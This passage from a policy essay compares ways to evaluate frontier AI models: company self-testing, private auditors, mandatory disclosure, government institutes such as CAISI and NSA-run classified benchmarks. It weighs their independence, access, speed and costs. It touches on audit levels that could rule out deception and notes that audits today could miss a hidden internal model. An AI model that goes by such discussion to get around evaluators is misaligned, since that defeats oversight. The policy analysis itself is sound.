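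The usual reply is that the order's clearinghouse is supposed to give priority to "remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches", as California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports. A stated priority is weak protection by itself. It probably matters more that the developer has the same model and may find the same flaw. Tests that use planted flaws or simulated networks also reveal few new flaws. A rule requiring testers to report every new flaw to the software's maker within a fixed time would solve most of the remaining problem.

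Companies worry that officials will leak their secrets to competitors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Mulani and Whittlestone would also restrict unedited reports to a few trusted staff and have companies help write the rules for sharing them. These measures reduce the risk of a careless leak more than the risk of theft by a skilled foreign hacker.

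Mulani and Whittlestone raise another difficulty that may be more important: companies that must report what they find have a reason not to look. They suggest promising companies that officials will use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps protecting the companies from lawsuits over it. But that protection could weaken companies' other duties, which Khan thinks would have no force without legal liability for severe harm.

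Hickok worries about citizens because the NSA would get early, privileged access to systems trained on enormous amounts of personal data. But testing a model's hacking ability doesn't require anyone's private conversations, and intelligence agencies can get such models without the tests. Clark said in June 2025 that all 18 US intelligence agencies were already using versions of Claude built for national security work. The privacy problem is real, but rules on agencies' everyday use of AI would protect people much more than a ban on testing would.

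### A small office may give false comfort

If an office as small as CAISI looks at a model briefly and finds nothing, the company can still advertise that the government reviewed its model. De Mooy even suggests that the government could encourage companies to volunteer by letting them say so. The public might then trust a label that means very little.

Testers can avoid some of this by refusing to certify any model as safe. More money would also help, and the amounts are modest. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) estimates that 15 to 30 classified evaluations a year would cost $20 million to $50 million, after a first year costing $30 million to $75 million. That is roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation, less than the $4 million DARPA paid the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge.

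### Who else could do it?

Most rules rely on companies to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 provisions and finds self-assessment in 90 of them. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, sometimes as an alternative to self-assessment. Tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do appear only twice in the sample, in the EU's code of practice and AISI's 2024 approach. Self-testing is fast and covers models that no outsider has seen, so it should continue, but it can't provide an independent warning.

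Private and non-profit evaluators are more independent, but usually only as far as the AI company allows. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that the leading developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes calls for a legal safe harbour for researchers who probe models without permission, because they may lose their access or face legal threats.

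Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A company could therefore probably hide a dangerous internal model from a private audit today. It could also keep the model from a government institute that depends on voluntary access.

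Mandatory disclosure would be the quickest to set up. Khan notes that templates already exist, including the reporting rules in California's SB 53, an AI safety law now in force. But under OpenAI's blueprint, a company would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to black out. The yearly audit would check only whether the company followed its framework. Khan suggests a fixed list of contents, a full copy for a regulator and someone to settle disputes about what the public may see.

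In a mixed scheme, the state sets the standards for tests and others run them. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes this for the European Union. A taskforce independent of industry would write standards for tests by developers, outside evaluators and the EU's own AI Office. It would also approve the outside evaluators and audit everyone's results, including the AI Office's.

The table gives a rough comparison.

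| Who tests | Independence | Access | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | None | Complete, including internal models | Fastest | Weak unless the law adds penalties |
| Private or non-profit evaluators | Moderate, lower if the company chooses and pays them | Whatever the company grants | Fast | Weak unless someone accredits them |
| The company, with mandatory disclosure | Low | Outsiders see reports, not models | Quick to set up | Good if a regulator sees the full report |
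| A government institute | High from companies, lower from politicians | Voluntary in the US and Britain, compulsory powers in the EU | Days to weeks | Good if it publishes results |
| Others, with questions set by the state | High if the state also chooses and pays them | Depends on the law or contract | Slower, because more organisations take part | Split, so blame is harder to place |

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial accounting. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep experts, and that private auditing prevents any one institution from controlling AI oversight. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in this conclusion. Khan points out that there are only about five leading American developers, and that government testing could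 be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

The two positions can be combined. Khan's argument is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, where government teams already exist and secret intelligence helps. The argument for private auditors is stronger for examining a company's security, management and staff practices, which requires many more people and little secret information. Dean Ball, who contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, also writes in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the federal government should have a robust capacity to test whether AI could help determined attackers cause catastrophes.

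### Proposals to change the American arrangement

The Federation of American Scientists' memo notes that the NSA helps write the classified benchmark and its director then decides which models exceed it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake. The memo proposes giving the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These are non-profit bodies that work for the government under long-term agreements and can't take money from the companies they would assess. They would report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it or is "undetermined", and the NSA's director would still decide. The "undetermined" option is useful because it lets testers admit that they ran out of time or couldn't get a model to show its full ability.

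This would catch technical errors but do much less to guard against political pressure. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all the centres the memo names. The reports would also stay classified. The memo acknowledges that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but calls them a significant improvement.

The memo rejects CAISI partly because it may be too small to test enough models within 30 days. Yet CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, less than two years after Anthropic signed its agreement with NIST. That yearly rate is similar to the one in the memo, though the evaluations may have been less thorough. Giving CAISI the same money might work just as well, and as a civilian agency, it could publish more.

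De Mooy puts the number of organisations with early access to restricted models at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The memo wants NIST to write criteria after public consultation, at a one-time cost of about $2.5 million. A trusted partner would need:

- A specific use for the model in protecting critical infrastructure.
- Enough security to protect its access.
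- A public benefit that matches its commercial advantage.
- Records of how it uses the model.

The memo draws on the experience of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which began in 2021 without published membership criteria and whose first members came largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. CISA's advisers later told the agency to clarify who could join. Published criteria would be fairer, but the security requirement could exclude the hospitals that most need help. Perhaps a hospital association or security company could qualify and use the model on their behalf.

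According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War has military expertise, but a move there would probably make it even harder to publish results.

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's tests mandatory and replace state laws on the same risks with federal ones. Khan's main concern is the order of these steps. Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests, including ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, companies would temporarily face neither state rules nor working federal ones. Congress could avoid this by keeping each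 state requirement in force until its federal replacement works.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence would greatly narrow several of these disputes. A company could test whether officials know too little by giving the same unreleased model to its own staff, a government institute and a private evaluator, and comparing their findings before they confer. A regulator could test whether payment biases auditors by assigning some auditors at random and comparing their findings with those of auditors chosen by companies. An inspector general could compare a testing centre's internal reports with the published versions. Evidence could also show whether compulsory reporting discourages companies from testing, but it would be hard to get because a company that stopped looking for danger would be unlikely to say so.

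No experiment can settle how much power a state should have, or whether an intelligence agency should help choose who gets a powerful model first. Londoño and Barnett could agree about every test score and still disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a release. Someone who mainly fears abuse by governments may accept a later warning if it means officials have less power. Others may be more afraid of an irreversible disaster and want the powers in place even if nobody ever uses them.

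The argument over secrecy is partly about facts, because researchers could estimate how much a published result helps attackers. It also depends on a value judgment about how much citizens are entitled to know about a danger their government has found.
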